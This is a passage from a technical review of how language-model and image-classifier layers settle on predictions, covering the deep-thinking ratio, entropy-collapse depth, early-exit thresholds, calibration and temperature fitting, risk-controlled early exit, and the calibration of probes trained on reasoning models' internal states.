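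Changing the measure of distance had a much larger effect. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, the correlations with accuracy were:

| Distance from the final layer | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| JSD | 0.869 | 0.895 |
| Cosine distance between states | 0.633 | 0.172 |
| KL divergence | −0.698 | 0.409 |

Chen and colleagues use the KL divergence from the final distribution to the earlier one. Flat early readouts make this divergence very large, not artificially small as they suggest. From a confident prediction to a flat distribution over 100,000 tokens, it is about 11.5 nats.

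The threshold may explain more. All three measures used the same settings, but if the final layer gives a token probability 1, a KL divergence threshold of 0.5 nats requires the earlier layer to give that token at least 61%, compared with 29% for JSD. The KL requirement is close to the 58% that JSD requires at $g = 0.25$, where JSD also did worse. The ratio's success may therefore depend on how much probability the rule requires near layer 31, and the scale of the logits there affects how many tokens meet that requirement.

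Chen and colleagues did not try fitting a temperature to each layer and recomputing the ratio. Multiplying all the logits at a layer by one factor would act somewhat like a change in $g$. The ratios would change, perhaps a lot, but the answers might keep roughly the same order, in which case the correlation with accuracy would remain.

### Selecting answers

Chen and colleagues also used the ratio to choose among answers, in a method they call Think@n. A model starts 48 answers to each question. The method computes the deep-thinking ratio of the first 50 tokens of each, stops the half with the lowest ratios, and takes a majority vote among the rest. This table compares its accuracy with a vote among all 48 and with a vote among the half with the highest self-certainty:

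| Model and benchmark | All 48 | Self-certainty | Think@n |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 92.7% | 87.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 93.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 80.0% | 78.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 73.8% | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
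| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 67.8% | 68.2% | 69.7% |

Think@n matched or beat the full vote every time, with about half the compute. However, it saves compute by stopping half of the answers, and any rule that did the same would save about as much. The main results don't include the obvious control, a vote among 24 randomly chosen answers. The gains are also small. AIME has 30 questions a year, so a gain of two percentage points is less than one question, and the full vote's accuracy on AIME 2025 is 92.7% in one of the paper's tables and 90.0% in another.

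Problems with scale matter less when a score is used only to select answers, as in Think@n. The score is useful if it picks better answers, whether or not the tokens it counts reflect deep thinking. A miscalibrated layer does no harm as long as the better answers still rank higher.

But for the same reason, the success of the selection does not show that the ratio measures thinking. On AIME 2025, selecting by the ratio over the first 50 tokens gave 94.7% accuracy, compared with 94.0% over whole answers and 92.0–92.7% over prefixes of 100 to 2,000 tokens. In the printed examples, the first 50 tokens mostly set up the problem, so they seem unlikely to indicate how much effort the model will put into the thousands of tokens that follow. They could indicate something else useful, such as whether the model has started on a sensible approach.

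### Entropy-collapse depth

Meng, Xie and Chen's method uses the entropy rule. A token's collapse depth $d_t$ is the first layer at which its logit-lens entropy is 0.25 nats or less, and an answer's score is the average over its tokens:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{d_t}{L}.$$

To save time, they check only seven layers (every fourth layer in a 28-layer model). If no layer qualifies, they set $d_t$ to $L$.

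This rule never compares a layer with the final prediction, so a confident but wrong prediction at layer 8 counts as a collapse. A token whose final prediction is still uncertain usually gets the maximum depth. An answer can therefore score highly because its predictions settled late or because many of them never settled.

The rule is also sensitive to the scale of the logits. With two candidate words, a margin of 2.5 logits gives an entropy of 0.27 nats, just over the threshold. Raising the logits by 10% lowers the entropy to 0.23, below the threshold. Because the checked layers are four apart, that change can move the token's collapse depth by four layers.

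Meng and colleagues began by comparing base models with versions that reinforcement learning had made better at reasoning. On mathematics problems, the entropy of the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell below 2.5 nats by layer 10, while the trained version stayed above 5 nats until between layers 15 and 20. They interpret this as a longer "deliberation phase". But the full set of plots uses only problems that the trained model solved and the base model failed, which could exaggerate the contrast.

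A fitted temperature could remove much of it, as it could remove the early rise in Llama's entropy profiles. If layer 10 of the base model can't yet predict the next token well, the fitted temperature would raise that layer's entropy, and the early "commitment" would disappear.

Within a single model, correct answers tended to collapse later. Meng and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 500 problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and sorted them into bins by $D(x)$. Accuracy rose steadily from 17% in the lowest bin to 41% in the highest. But $D(x)$ predicted the correctness of individual answers only weakly, with a rank correlation of about 0.15 and an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. This suggests caution about the correlations Chen and colleagues report, since averaging within five bins reduces noise and can make a weak predictor look excellent.

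The method uses this weak signal to break ties. It builds on power sampling, which repeatedly rewrites the end of an answer and tends to accept versions that the model finds more probable. Meng and colleagues add the collapse depth to the score:

$$S(x) = 4\log p(x) + 5\,D(x).$$

Since $D(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, it can reverse the order of two answers only if their log-probabilities differ by less than 1.25 nats. Even so, accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of three models and four benchmarks, with a median gain of about 4 percentage points. The largest gain, 14.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B on the programming test HumanEval, is surprising for a term that can only reorder answers this close, and no variance between runs is reported.

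As with Think@n, the gains could be real even if collapse depth has nothing to do with deliberation. Checking only layers 16, 20, 24 and 28 gave 76.6% on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, almost the same as the usual 76.7%. Checking only the first four layers gave 72.8%, worse than power sampling without any depth term (74.8%). So the useful signal comes from the upper half of the network. Replacing $D(x)$ with the share of tokens whose output entropy exceeds 0.25 nats would be a good control for whether depth matters. Meng and colleagues also call the method robust to the choice of entropy threshold, but the table they cite for this lists only the values they searched over.

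### One threshold for three models

Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, applied the deep-thinking ratio to Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B and Llama-8B, three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. They call the JSD threshold architecture-specific, which would make sense because the scale of the logits differs between models, but their settings list 0.5 for all three. They acknowledge that the distribution of JSD values differs between models, so the rates of deep tokens are not comparable.

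They apply the final normalisation and use the strict rule, under which a token settles only when its JSD stays below the threshold at every later layer. This rule can only raise the number of deep tokens. Their threshold may also differ in effect from Chen and colleagues'. They computed the divergence with the Python library SciPy, whose function returns the square root of the JSD, in nats by default. If they used that output directly, their threshold of 0.5 would require a layer to give 44% to a token that the final layer predicts with certainty, compared with 29% if Chen and colleagues measured in bits.

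Between 46% and 76% of all tokens counted as deep, and the most common of these were spaces, punctuation and function words such as "the". In Chen and colleagues' heatmap of one GPT-OSS answer, by contrast, function words often settle early and the tokens after operators such as "=" settle late. The two findings may still be compatible, because when so many tokens are deep, very common words can top the list even if most of their occurrences settle early. To compare the findings, one would need to know what fraction of each word's occurrences settles late.

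Yauw and colleagues found one apparent link between deep tokens and reasoning. They picked out tokens at which the model's final state was unusually closely related to the correct answer, and on average 82% of these were deep. They call this decisive evidence that such tokens form a subset of the deep ones. But 46–76% of all tokens counted as deep, so a random selection would often come fairly close to 82%.

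### Settling by rank

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, avoided the scale problem by tracking ranks. They used the tuned lens on GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, and recorded the first layer at which the model's eventual prediction reached rank 1. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, this happened on average at around layer 5 for determiners such as "the" and at about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. The results were similar when they instead recorded the layer from which the token stayed at rank 1.

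Changing the temperature could not produce this difference, but the difference may not show that easy words need less computation. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most common tokens ranked first more than 75% of the time, although these tokens made up only about a third of the final predictions. About 80% of these first-layer predictions were wrong. If a readout always ranked "the" first, every "the" would appear to settle at layer 1. Using the last crossing would not help, because "the" would stay first at every layer.

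Their results on facts are harder to explain this way. When Pythia-6.9B correctly gave a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the first token reached rank 1 at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. A default guess is unlikely to produce a word like "City", so the earlier tokens of the answer must have made it easier to predict. Chen and colleagues saw something similar with JSD in an answer that repeated the number 13, which emerged at earlier layers once it had already appeared.

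Ranks still depend on the readout. Common words dominated the early guesses with the tuned lens, whereas most early guesses with the logit lens were rare tokens. Temperature can't account for this difference. To check whether training had biased the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues cut the weight of "the" in its loss by a factor of 1,000, but "the" was still the second most common early guess. This makes a simple training artefact less likely, although a lens trained to imitate the model's output should still predict common words whenever a state contains little information it can use.

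They also found a pattern in multiple-choice questions that they could test without a lens. By the middle layers, the valid options (A, B, C and D on MMLU) had risen to the top ranks, and the later layers chose among them. To check this, they took Pythia-6.9B's internal state from a question about a sentence's sentiment and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when the insertion was in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was in a late one. In Pythia-6.9B, GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B, this switch happened near the layer that the ranks predicted. In Llama3-8B, the ranks predicted a later switch than the one that occurred, because similar but invalid answers, such as "neutral" and lowercase letters, kept some valid options out of the top ranks.

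### Whether later layers do new work

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* is the most useful direct comparison of the two kinds of measure, because it plots each layer's KL divergence from the final output beside the overlap between that layer's top five tokens and the final top five. The plots are for Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The divergence starts to fall and the overlap starts to rise sharply at about the same point, near the middle of the network.

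If the later layers only made the logits larger, the KL divergence would fall but the top-five overlap would stay flat. The overlap rises, so the later layers also change which tokens are in the top five. Scale may still account for part of the fall in KL divergence, and fitting a temperature at each layer would show how much. The overlap does not reflect the order of the five tokens.

Interventions in the same study support the idea that layers change role around the middle of the model. Skipping a layer in the second half hurt the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer, but it hardly changed the model's computations at later positions in the text. This suggests that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and produces little that later tokens can use. The test compares internal states directly, so it doesn't require a lens or a temperature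 setting.

If models used more of their depth on harder problems, the important layers should shift later as difficulty increases. The study tested this with a "depth score", the average layer number weighted by how strongly skipping each layer affected later positions. The score did not increase with the difficulty of MATH benchmark problems or with the number of steps in a multi-step factual question, though there were only 20 examples at each level. This is evidence against treating late-settling tokens as a sign of extra effort, although the score measures effects on later positions, while settling depth concerns the current one.

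Transformers don't all use their depth in the same way. Small models that the researchers trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps of a calculation. Existing models seem instead to spread similar computation over more layers when they are deeper. When the researchers learned linear maps from the states of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to those of a 14-billion-parameter one, layers at the same relative depth matched best. Settling depths in different models are therefore easier to compare as fractions of the total than as layer numbers.

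*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extends this work to Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters, including base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions. It reports that models underuse their depth across sizes, kinds of training and tasks, but calls for more robust and better validated measures of effective depth.

### How close the runner-up is

Several findings therefore hold under criteria that do not depend on scale. The leading tokens start to resemble the final ones around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, later tokens of a factual answer settle earlier than its first token, and function words reach rank 1 before content words, although the caveat about default guesses applies to this last finding. The link between late settling and correct answers has not yet been confirmed under such criteria. It would be easy to test by measuring the share of tokens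 whose final prediction first reaches rank 1 after 85% of the layers, and correlating that share with accuracy.

Such a test would have its own weakness, because top-1 stability ignores how close the runner-up is. Suppose "Paris" has a logit of 5.00 and "Lyon" 4.99 from layer 20 to layer 31, and then "Paris" pulls far ahead in the last layer. By rank, the prediction settled at layer 20, and stopping the model there would give the same top word as the last layer. But the two words were practically tied through layer 31, and a tiny change could have reversed them.

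The raw margin between the two logits would reveal the tie, but it grows with scale. A ratio of margins does not. One could divide the gap between the first and second tokens by the gap between the first and the tenth:

$$r = \frac{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(10)}}.$$

If the tenth token has a logit of 1, then $r$ is 0.0025 in the near-tie between "Paris" and "Lyon". If the logit for "Lyon" drops to 2, $r$ rises to 0.75. A rule that required the final token to rank first and $r$ to exceed some minimum would exclude near-ties, and a layer's scale would not affect when its predictions counted as settled.

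## Early-exit classifiers and their thresholds

Settling depth is measured by comparing each layer with an output that the model has already produced. An early-exit network has to decide whether to stop before its later predictions exist, so it relies on the confidence of the current exit. The average layer at which such a network stops depends on the scale of the logits at every exit, the threshold, and what the designer counts as an acceptable answer, so it is not a direct measure of the depth at which the answer becomes available.

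### The exit rule

The network stops at the first exit whose confidence reaches a threshold $\lambda$. If none does, the last exit gives the answer. Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024) note in *Fast yet Safe* that systems often use the same $\lambda$ at every exit. Unlike the logit lens, the exits are usually trained, often on the sum of all their losses, and this training sets the scale of each exit's logits. But an exit that overfits will still be overconfident on new inputs.

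### One threshold acting as several

Suppose a network for a two-class task has two exits before its final output, both with a threshold of 90%. The logits are twice the correct size at exit 1 and half the correct size at exit 2, so the fitted temperatures are 2 and 0.5.

A raw confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. After correction, those odds become 3 to 1 at exit 1 and 81 to 1 at exit 2. The single threshold of 90% therefore acts as a threshold of 75% at the first exit and 98.8% at the second. For two classes and a fitted temperature of $T_\ell$, the threshold in corrected terms is

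$$\lambda_\ell^* = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T_\ell}\,\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\right).$$

If an input's answer at exit 1 has an 80% chance of being right, the network will report 94% confidence and stop. Another input may reach exit 2 with an answer that has a 95% chance of being right, but the network will report only 81% confidence and continue to the end. The network therefore spends more computation on the input that already had the more reliable answer, and judging by exit depth would make the first input look easier.

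*Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) warns that overconfident exits lower accuracy by stopping too soon unless someone tunes their thresholds. This warning doesn't cover underconfident exits, which waste computation by stopping too late.

### When separate thresholds are enough

Giving each exit its own threshold solves the problem in this example. Thresholds of 98.8% at exit 1 and 75% at exit 2, applied to the uncorrected confidences, both correspond to a corrected confidence of 90%. Exactly the same inputs therefore leave at each exit as would leave with corrected temperatures and a single 90% threshold.

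One common way of choosing thresholds starts with the share of inputs that should leave at each exit. Kubaty and colleagues make this share proportional to $q^j$ at exit $j$. With $q = 0.5$ and three exits, 57% of inputs leave at the first, 29% at the second and 14% at the last. They use validation data to find the confidence threshold that produces each share. Under this method, a correction that keeps the inputs in the same order of confidence does not change which ones leave.

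With three or more classes, changing the temperature can reorder the inputs, as an earlier example showed. Separate thresholds can't make up for this. If the raw scores rank input A above input B and the correction reverses that order, no threshold on the raw scores can let B exit early while A continues.

### A Bayesian correction

In *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks*, Meronen, Trapp and colleagues (2023) studied MSDNet, an image classifier designed for early exits. On CIFAR-100, its exits gave many wrong answers with high confidence, so the model stopped processing hard images too early.

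Their correction had two parts. They replaced the trained weights in the last layer of each exit with a Gaussian distribution centred on those weights, a method known as a Laplace approximation, and averaged the probabilities over samples from it. Each exit also got its own temperature and its own prior variance, which they chose together on validation data. The other part averaged the predictions of all the exits reached so far, giving more weight to later ones. For the medium-sized network on CIFAR-100, averaged over a range of compute budgets, the results were:

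| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.1% | 0.190 |
| Laplace approximation and temperature | 73.9% | 0.083 |
| Averaging over exits | 75.0% | 0.050 |
| Both | 75.0% | 0.026 |

Across three network sizes and three datasets, the Laplace approximation with fitted temperatures lowered ECE in all nine cases, but it also lowered accuracy each time, by 0.04 to 0.5 percentage points. Averaging over exits raised accuracy every time, even for the smallest network on ImageNet, where it also raised ECE from 0.019 to 0.055. Better calibration didn't help, possibly because Meronen and colleagues set the thresholds separately for each exit on validation data, which would have offset most of a general change in sharpness.

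In another experiment, the corrected network determined when to stop, but the original network supplied the answers. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was still better than with the original network's stopping decisions. However, the corrected network included the averaging, which combines information from several exits and can change how inputs rank by confidence, so the improvement may not come from calibration.

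### An overconfident network that beats a calibrated one

Kubaty and colleagues tested directly whether calibration helps early-exit networks. They trained MSDNet on CIFAR-100 and fitted a temperature to each intermediate exit. They then made two miscalibrated copies, multiplying the fitted temperatures by 3.0 to make one underconfident and by 0.3 to make the other overconfident. The overconfident copy had a much worse ECE than the calibrated network but was more accurate for the same amount of computation.

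According to the paper's appendix, every network got its own thresholds by the method of fixed shares. Multiplying the temperatures by 0.3 could therefore change only which inputs left early, not how many, by giving more weight to the gap between the top two classes. The improvement must have come from the sharper softmax ranking the images better, so it does not show that overconfidence itself helps. With a fixed threshold of 90%, the same change would have sent many more images out early.

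The direction of the original miscalibration probably matters too. Meronen and colleagues started from overconfident exits, and flattening their probabilities slightly lowered accuracy. Kubaty and colleagues' networks may have started out underconfident, because their training mixed pairs of images together, which tends to lower confidence. Their results for another network, ResNet-34, support this. Before calibration, its ECE was 0.21 on photographs like those in its training set but only 0.04 on clip art, where it was less than half as accurate. An underconfident network would behave this way, because its low confidence would be closer to its accuracy on the harder images. If their MSDNet was also underconfident, fitting temperatures sharpened its probabilities and the factor of 0.3 sharpened them further. Both studies would then fit the explanation that sharper probabilities rank images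 better for early exit.

Kubaty and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why calibration isn't enough. If every exit gave the true probability of each class for each input, all the exits would give the same output, and only the first would be worth keeping. Weaker forms of calibration let the exits differ, but they don't guarantee that later ones are better. Suppose exit 1 is 70% confident in its prediction for each of 100 images and gets 70 right. A useful later exit might divide them into 50 images at 95% and 50 at 45%. A later exit that also gave all 100 images 70% would be just as well calibrated but would add nothing. To guarantee an improvement on average, each later exit must divide the earlier groups more finely.

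### Predicting whether more computation will help

Calibrated confidence gives the chance that the current answer is right, but the decision to stop should also depend on how much the later layers would improve that chance. Suppose the current answer for image A has a 60% chance of being right, and the answer at the last exit would have a 95% chance. For image B, which is badly blurred, the chances are 30% and 32%. A confidence threshold of 50% would stop A and continue with B, although continuing would add 35 percentage points for A and only 2 for B.

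Kubaty and colleagues call their alternative early-exit failure prediction. If $\hat y_m$ is the answer at exit $m$, $y$ is the correct answer and $M$ is the last exit, the ideal decision is

$$s_m = \begin{cases} 1\ (\text{stop}) & \text{if } \hat y_m = y, \text{ or } \hat y_e \ne y \text{ for every } e \text{ from } m \text{ to } M,\\ 0\ (\text{continue}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The network should continue only if its current answer is wrong and a later one will be right. This is unknown at run time, so Kubaty and colleagues train a small extra network at each exit to predict $s_m$. They keep the original network fixed and compute $s_m$ from all the exits' answers on held-out images. The extra network receives the probabilities that its exit and the earlier ones assign to its exit's top five classes, and the system stops when the extra network's output passes a threshold.

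They measure any exit score by its AUROC for predicting $s_m$, which they call the EEFP score. For ResNet-34 on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the latest version of the paper gives these accuracies at three compute budgets:

| Score used for exiting | 25% of compute | 50% | 75% | ECE | EEFP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 48.2% | 62.4% | 65.7% | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Confidence after fitting temperatures | 48.9% | 63.0% | 65.7% | 0.02 | 0.74 |
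| Extra network predicting correctness only | 49.1% | 63.5% | 66.6% | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Extra network predicting $s_m$ | 50.7% | 64.1% | 67.0% | 0.26 | 0.78 |

The third row is a control in which the same kind of extra network is trained only to predict whether the current answer is right. This accounts for about an eighth of the gain over temperature scaling at the smallest budget, about half at the middle one and about two thirds at the largest. The rest comes from predicting whether later exits will do better. When the extra networks received only the top class's probabilities, the two training targets gave nearly the same accuracy, so recognising hopeless inputs seems to require the runner-up's probability as well.

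The gains are smaller on ImageNet. With EfficientNet-B2, failure prediction beat temperature scaling by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 percentage points at the three budgets. With ResNet-34, failure prediction did better in 10 of 15 comparisons on kinds of image that were not in the training data, such as sketches and paintings.

The paper also gives a formula for the probability that stopping is right. It adds the chance that the current answer is right to the product of every exit's chance of being wrong. This treats the exits' errors as independent, but they overlap because the exits share layers. If three exits are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, the formula gives 62% at the first exit. If later exits fail only on inputs that earlier ones also got wrong, the true probability is 80%. The extra networks avoid this error by learning $s_m$ from examples. However, they count a correct answer at the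 next exit and one at the last equally, although reaching the last takes far more computation.

### What calibration is still for

Calibration still matters when someone has to decide whether to trust an answer. The failure-prediction score's ECE of 0.26 does no harm when the score is used only to decide where to stop. But a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean the answer has a 90% chance of being right, because it may mean either that the answer is probably right or that no later exit will get it right either. Trusting the answer therefore requires a separate, calibrated probability, which the exit's own softmax can provide after a temperature fit.

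The temperature fitted for an exit has to account for which inputs reach that exit. Suppose exit 2 would be right on 90% of all inputs, but the easiest 60% leave at exit 1. If exit 2 would have been right on 98% of those, it is right on only 78% of the rest. A temperature fitted to all inputs could leave exit 2 overconfident on the ones it receives, so one should check calibration on the answers the system gives at each exit.

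### Guarantees for language models

In a language model, an early exit can also affect later tokens, because each token becomes part of the context for the next. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, therefore calibrated the threshold on complete outputs. Their method, CALM, uses one threshold for all layers of an 8-layer T5 decoder, whose exits they trained together. (A variant lowers the threshold as the text gets longer, since late errors do less damage.)

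The user chooses a tolerance $\delta$ for how much the early-exit text may differ, on average, from the full model's text. CALM starts with a high threshold and lowers it in steps, running a statistical test at each step on a calibration set of prompts. It stops at the first threshold that fails and keeps the one before. The chosen threshold meets the tolerance with at least 95% probability over the choice of calibration set. The user can instead limit how much worse the early-exit text scores than the full model's against reference answers.

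This guarantee does not require calibrated confidences. The test measures the output at each threshold setting, so doubling the logits at every exit would only change the threshold needed. If the scale is wrong at just some exits, the guarantee still holds, but early exits save less computation. In the earlier two-class example, a shared threshold would have to rise to 98.8% to make exit 1 as strict as intended. Exit 2 would then require a corrected confidence of 99.98%, so almost no inputs would exit there.

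Jazbec and colleagues extended risk control to image classification and other tasks with a less conservative rule. Let $\hat R(\lambda)$ be the average loss from exiting early on $n$ calibration examples, and $B$ the largest possible loss. They choose the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \epsilon.$$

The expected loss on new inputs is then at most $\epsilon$, if they come from the same distribution as the calibration examples and accuracy improves on average from one exit to the next. With 100 examples, $B = 1$ and a limit of 5%, the average loss on the calibration set must be at most 4.05%. With a limit of 1%, it must be almost zero. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) reports that such strict limits are hard to meet in practice. With a limit of 0.01 for T5-large on the SamSum summarisation dataset, every risk-control method in the comparison,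 including the paper's own, exceeded the limit.

Jazbec and colleagues can also use the Brier score to limit how much worse the early probabilities are than the final layer's. This protects the quality of the probabilities as well as the answers, but only relative to the final layer, which may be overconfident. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) applies risk control to reasoning models and adds a lower threshold that stops the model on problems it seems unable to solve, much as failure prediction does for images.

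### The same confidence on different kinds of text

Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, shows how much the right threshold can vary even at a single exit. The main experiment attached a trained readout to layer 14 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. An early token counted as acceptable if it was among the full model's most likely tokens, meaning the smallest set holding 90% of the probability. For each of seven kinds of text, Kaplan found the lowest threshold at which 90% of early tokens were acceptable. Six of them were:

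| Kind of text | Threshold needed | Early tokens at that threshold | Early tokens at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.30 | 96.4% | 50.4% |
| Information extraction | 0.62 | 66.9% | 30.0% |
| Customer-service replies | 0.70 | 56.8% | 21.8% |
| Explanations in English | 0.89 | 21.8% | 9.1% |
| Python code | 0.93 | 29.3% | 18.2% |
| Explanations in Chinese | 0.98 | 7.6% | 7.6% |

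Miscalibration explains only part of this variation. Suppose a perfectly calibrated readout gives 99% to four fifths of the tokens in one kind of text and 60% to the rest. Accepting all of them gives an average of 91%, so a threshold of 0.6 is enough to reach 90%. If the proportions are reversed in another kind of text, accepting everything gives only 68%, and the threshold has to be higher. For Chinese, though, the readout must have been overconfident. At thresholds slightly below 0.98, fewer than 90% of the early tokens were acceptable, although the readout had given each a probability of almost 98% or more.

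The choice of confidence measure mattered much less. In a smaller Qwen model, Kaplan compared the top probability, the gap between the top two probabilities, and the entropy. When the same share of tokens exited early under each measure, the share of those tokens that was acceptable differed by about two percentage points. Changing the measure can reorder tokens by confidence, as changing the temperature can, so this small difference suggests that reordering may matter less here than in Kubaty and colleagues' image classifiers.

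Wen and Feng (2026), in *SpecBound*, keep one threshold for all layers and change the temperature instead. They found that shallow exits in language models sometimes gave high confidence to wrong tokens, so they divide the logits at layer $\ell$ by

$$T_\ell = 1 + \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\Big),$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$ in their main experiments. This makes the first layer's temperature about 1.19 and the last layer's exactly 1. They chose this straight line by hand rather than fitting a temperature to each layer. Dau and colleagues' measurements suggest a different shape, at least for the recurrent model Sona, whose fitted temperature stayed roughly constant at shallow depths and dropped only at full depth.

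How much stricter this makes the first layer depends on the number of serious rival tokens. With a threshold of 0.55, which appears to be the setting *SpecBound* uses, a token with a single rival needs a raw confidence of 56% to pass. With 32,000 equally likely rivals, about the size of the vocabulary of Vicuna, one of the paper's models, it needs 90%. A mistake in the schedule wastes time but leaves the final text the same as without early exits, because *SpecBound* treats early tokens as drafts and checks them with the full model before output.

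### What an average exit layer means

CALM shows how far the average exit layer can move when the model and the task stay the same. These are the average numbers of decoder layers used per token, out of eight:

| Exit rule | Summarising news | Translation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer whose top token matches the final one | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gap between top two probabilities, $\delta = 0.25$ | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
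| Gap between top two probabilities, $\delta = 0.1$ | 5.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Trained exit classifier, $\delta = 0.1$ | 7.2 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Similarity between successive states, $\delta = 0.1$ | 8.0 | 7.7 | 2.0 |

For summarisation, the average ranges from 1.5 layers to all eight. The first rule needs to know the final token in advance, so no real system could use it, but it shows that this token usually ranked first long before the other rules could safely stop. An average of 5.7 layers therefore depends as much on the confidence measure and the tolerance as on when the model reaches its final prediction.

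The readout matters just as much. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) applied models' own unembeddings to their intermediate layers and stopped when the logits had a high enough cosine similarity to the final ones. Cosine similarity ignores scale. Even with the final logits known in advance, Llama3-8B could skip only 0.2% of its layers on MMLU without losing more than 5% in accuracy, compared with 4.7% for the older Llama2-7B. Kaplan's trained readout let the similar Llama-3.1-8B produce 55% of its tokens from layer 16 of 32 at a threshold of 0.85. The two studies used different texts and standards of quality, but much of the difference probably comes from the readout. In a small Qwen model, Kaplan found that the unembedding alone gave an acceptable token less than 2% of the time at half depth, compared with 61–78% for a trained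 readout.

An early exit can also come before the model has worked out the answer. Kaplan gave three models 60 arithmetic problems, all of which they solved when run in full. With exits at half depth and a threshold of 0.7, they solved 10, 12 and 28. A threshold of 0.30 had seemed safe on arithmetic for the model that solved 10. The model that solved 12 produced 69% of its tokens early, and in the token-by-token test 87% of its early predictions on arithmetic had been acceptable. Both percentages mostly reflected routine wording, because a typical response had about 200 tokens and perhaps five of them stated the answer. When asked for the mileage of a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons, the early-exit system began with a plausible explanation and then gave the distance as 1,000 miles.

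Some of these errors may come from the early-exit system rather than the exit layer itself. When a token exits early, the upper layers never process it, so later tokens rely on approximations of the missing states. To find how early the correct answer is available, one would run every layer on the text before the answer, then measure each exit's accuracy at the answer tokens. Calibrated confidence would show whether an exit's correct predictions can be distinguished from its wrong ones.

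## Probes and the moment a reasoning model knows its answer

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Researchers usually use probes to investigate how far into that text, and at which layer, the model already has its answer. A probe learns its own weights, and the details of its training determine how sharp its probabilities are.

### What sets a probe's temperature

The simplest probe distinguishes two outcomes, such as a right and a wrong final answer. It computes the log-odds $z = w\cdot h + b$ from a state $h$ and converts them to the probability $\sigma(z)$. Logistic regression fits $w$ and $b$ by minimising the average log-loss on labelled examples. If a flat boundary separates the two classes perfectly, this loss has no minimum. Doubling $w$ and $b$ then keeps every example on the correct side and lowers the loss by making every prediction more confident,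 so the weights grow for as long as training continues.

Researchers usually stop this growth with a penalty on large weights. Suppose the state is a single number $x$. Half of the training examples have $x = 1$ and a right answer, and the other half have $x = -1$ and a wrong one. By symmetry $b = 0$, and with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ the probe minimises

$$\log(1+e^{-w}) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma(-w)}{w}.$$

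With $\lambda = 0.354$, the weight is 0.85 and the probe's probability at $x = 1$ is 70%. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.0086 raises the weight to 3.48 and the probability to 97%. Both probes have their boundary at zero and rank all inputs in the same order. The second probe's log-odds are 4.1 times the first's at every input, so the difference between 70% and 97% is a temperature confound.

Training length has the same effect. Without a penalty, a probe that starts at $w = 0$ and learns in small steps takes about 16 times as many steps to reach 97% as to reach 70%.

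Larger inputs also make a probe more confident. If $x$ is twice as large, half the weight gives the same log-odds, and the penalty is a quarter as large. Multiplying $x$ by 6.4 would move the first probe from 70% to 97% at the same $\lambda$. The residual stream usually grows with depth, so if researchers train one probe per layer with the same $\lambda$ and do not normalise the states, the later probes may be sharper only because their inputs are larger.

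If the classes overlap, the best weights are finite even without a penalty, and rescaling them cannot improve the training loss. But probes have so many inputs that the classes rarely overlap in their training data. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, the probe for the language model Qwen3-14B has 5,120 inputs and 9,987 training examples. A theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that a flat boundary can separate more than 99% of all possible labellings of that many points, unless the points are specially arranged. The penalty therefore has a large effect on the scale of the weights.

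The study searched over eleven penalty strengths, every layer and two kinds of internal state, using validation questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. A smaller value of $C$ means a stronger penalty, and the search selected $C = 0.005$ for Qwen3-14B and $C = 1.0$ for Ministral-3-8B. ECE was one of the three selection criteria, so the search was partly a way of fitting a temperature.

Probe configurations with nearly the same validation score could still differ widely in calibration error on other datasets. For each model, the study examined 40 configurations whose Brier scores on the validation questions were within 0.005 of the best. On EntityQuestions, the selected Qwen probe had an ECE of 1.4%, while the worst of the 40 had 7.9%. On NQ-open, the figures were 7.8% and 16.4%.

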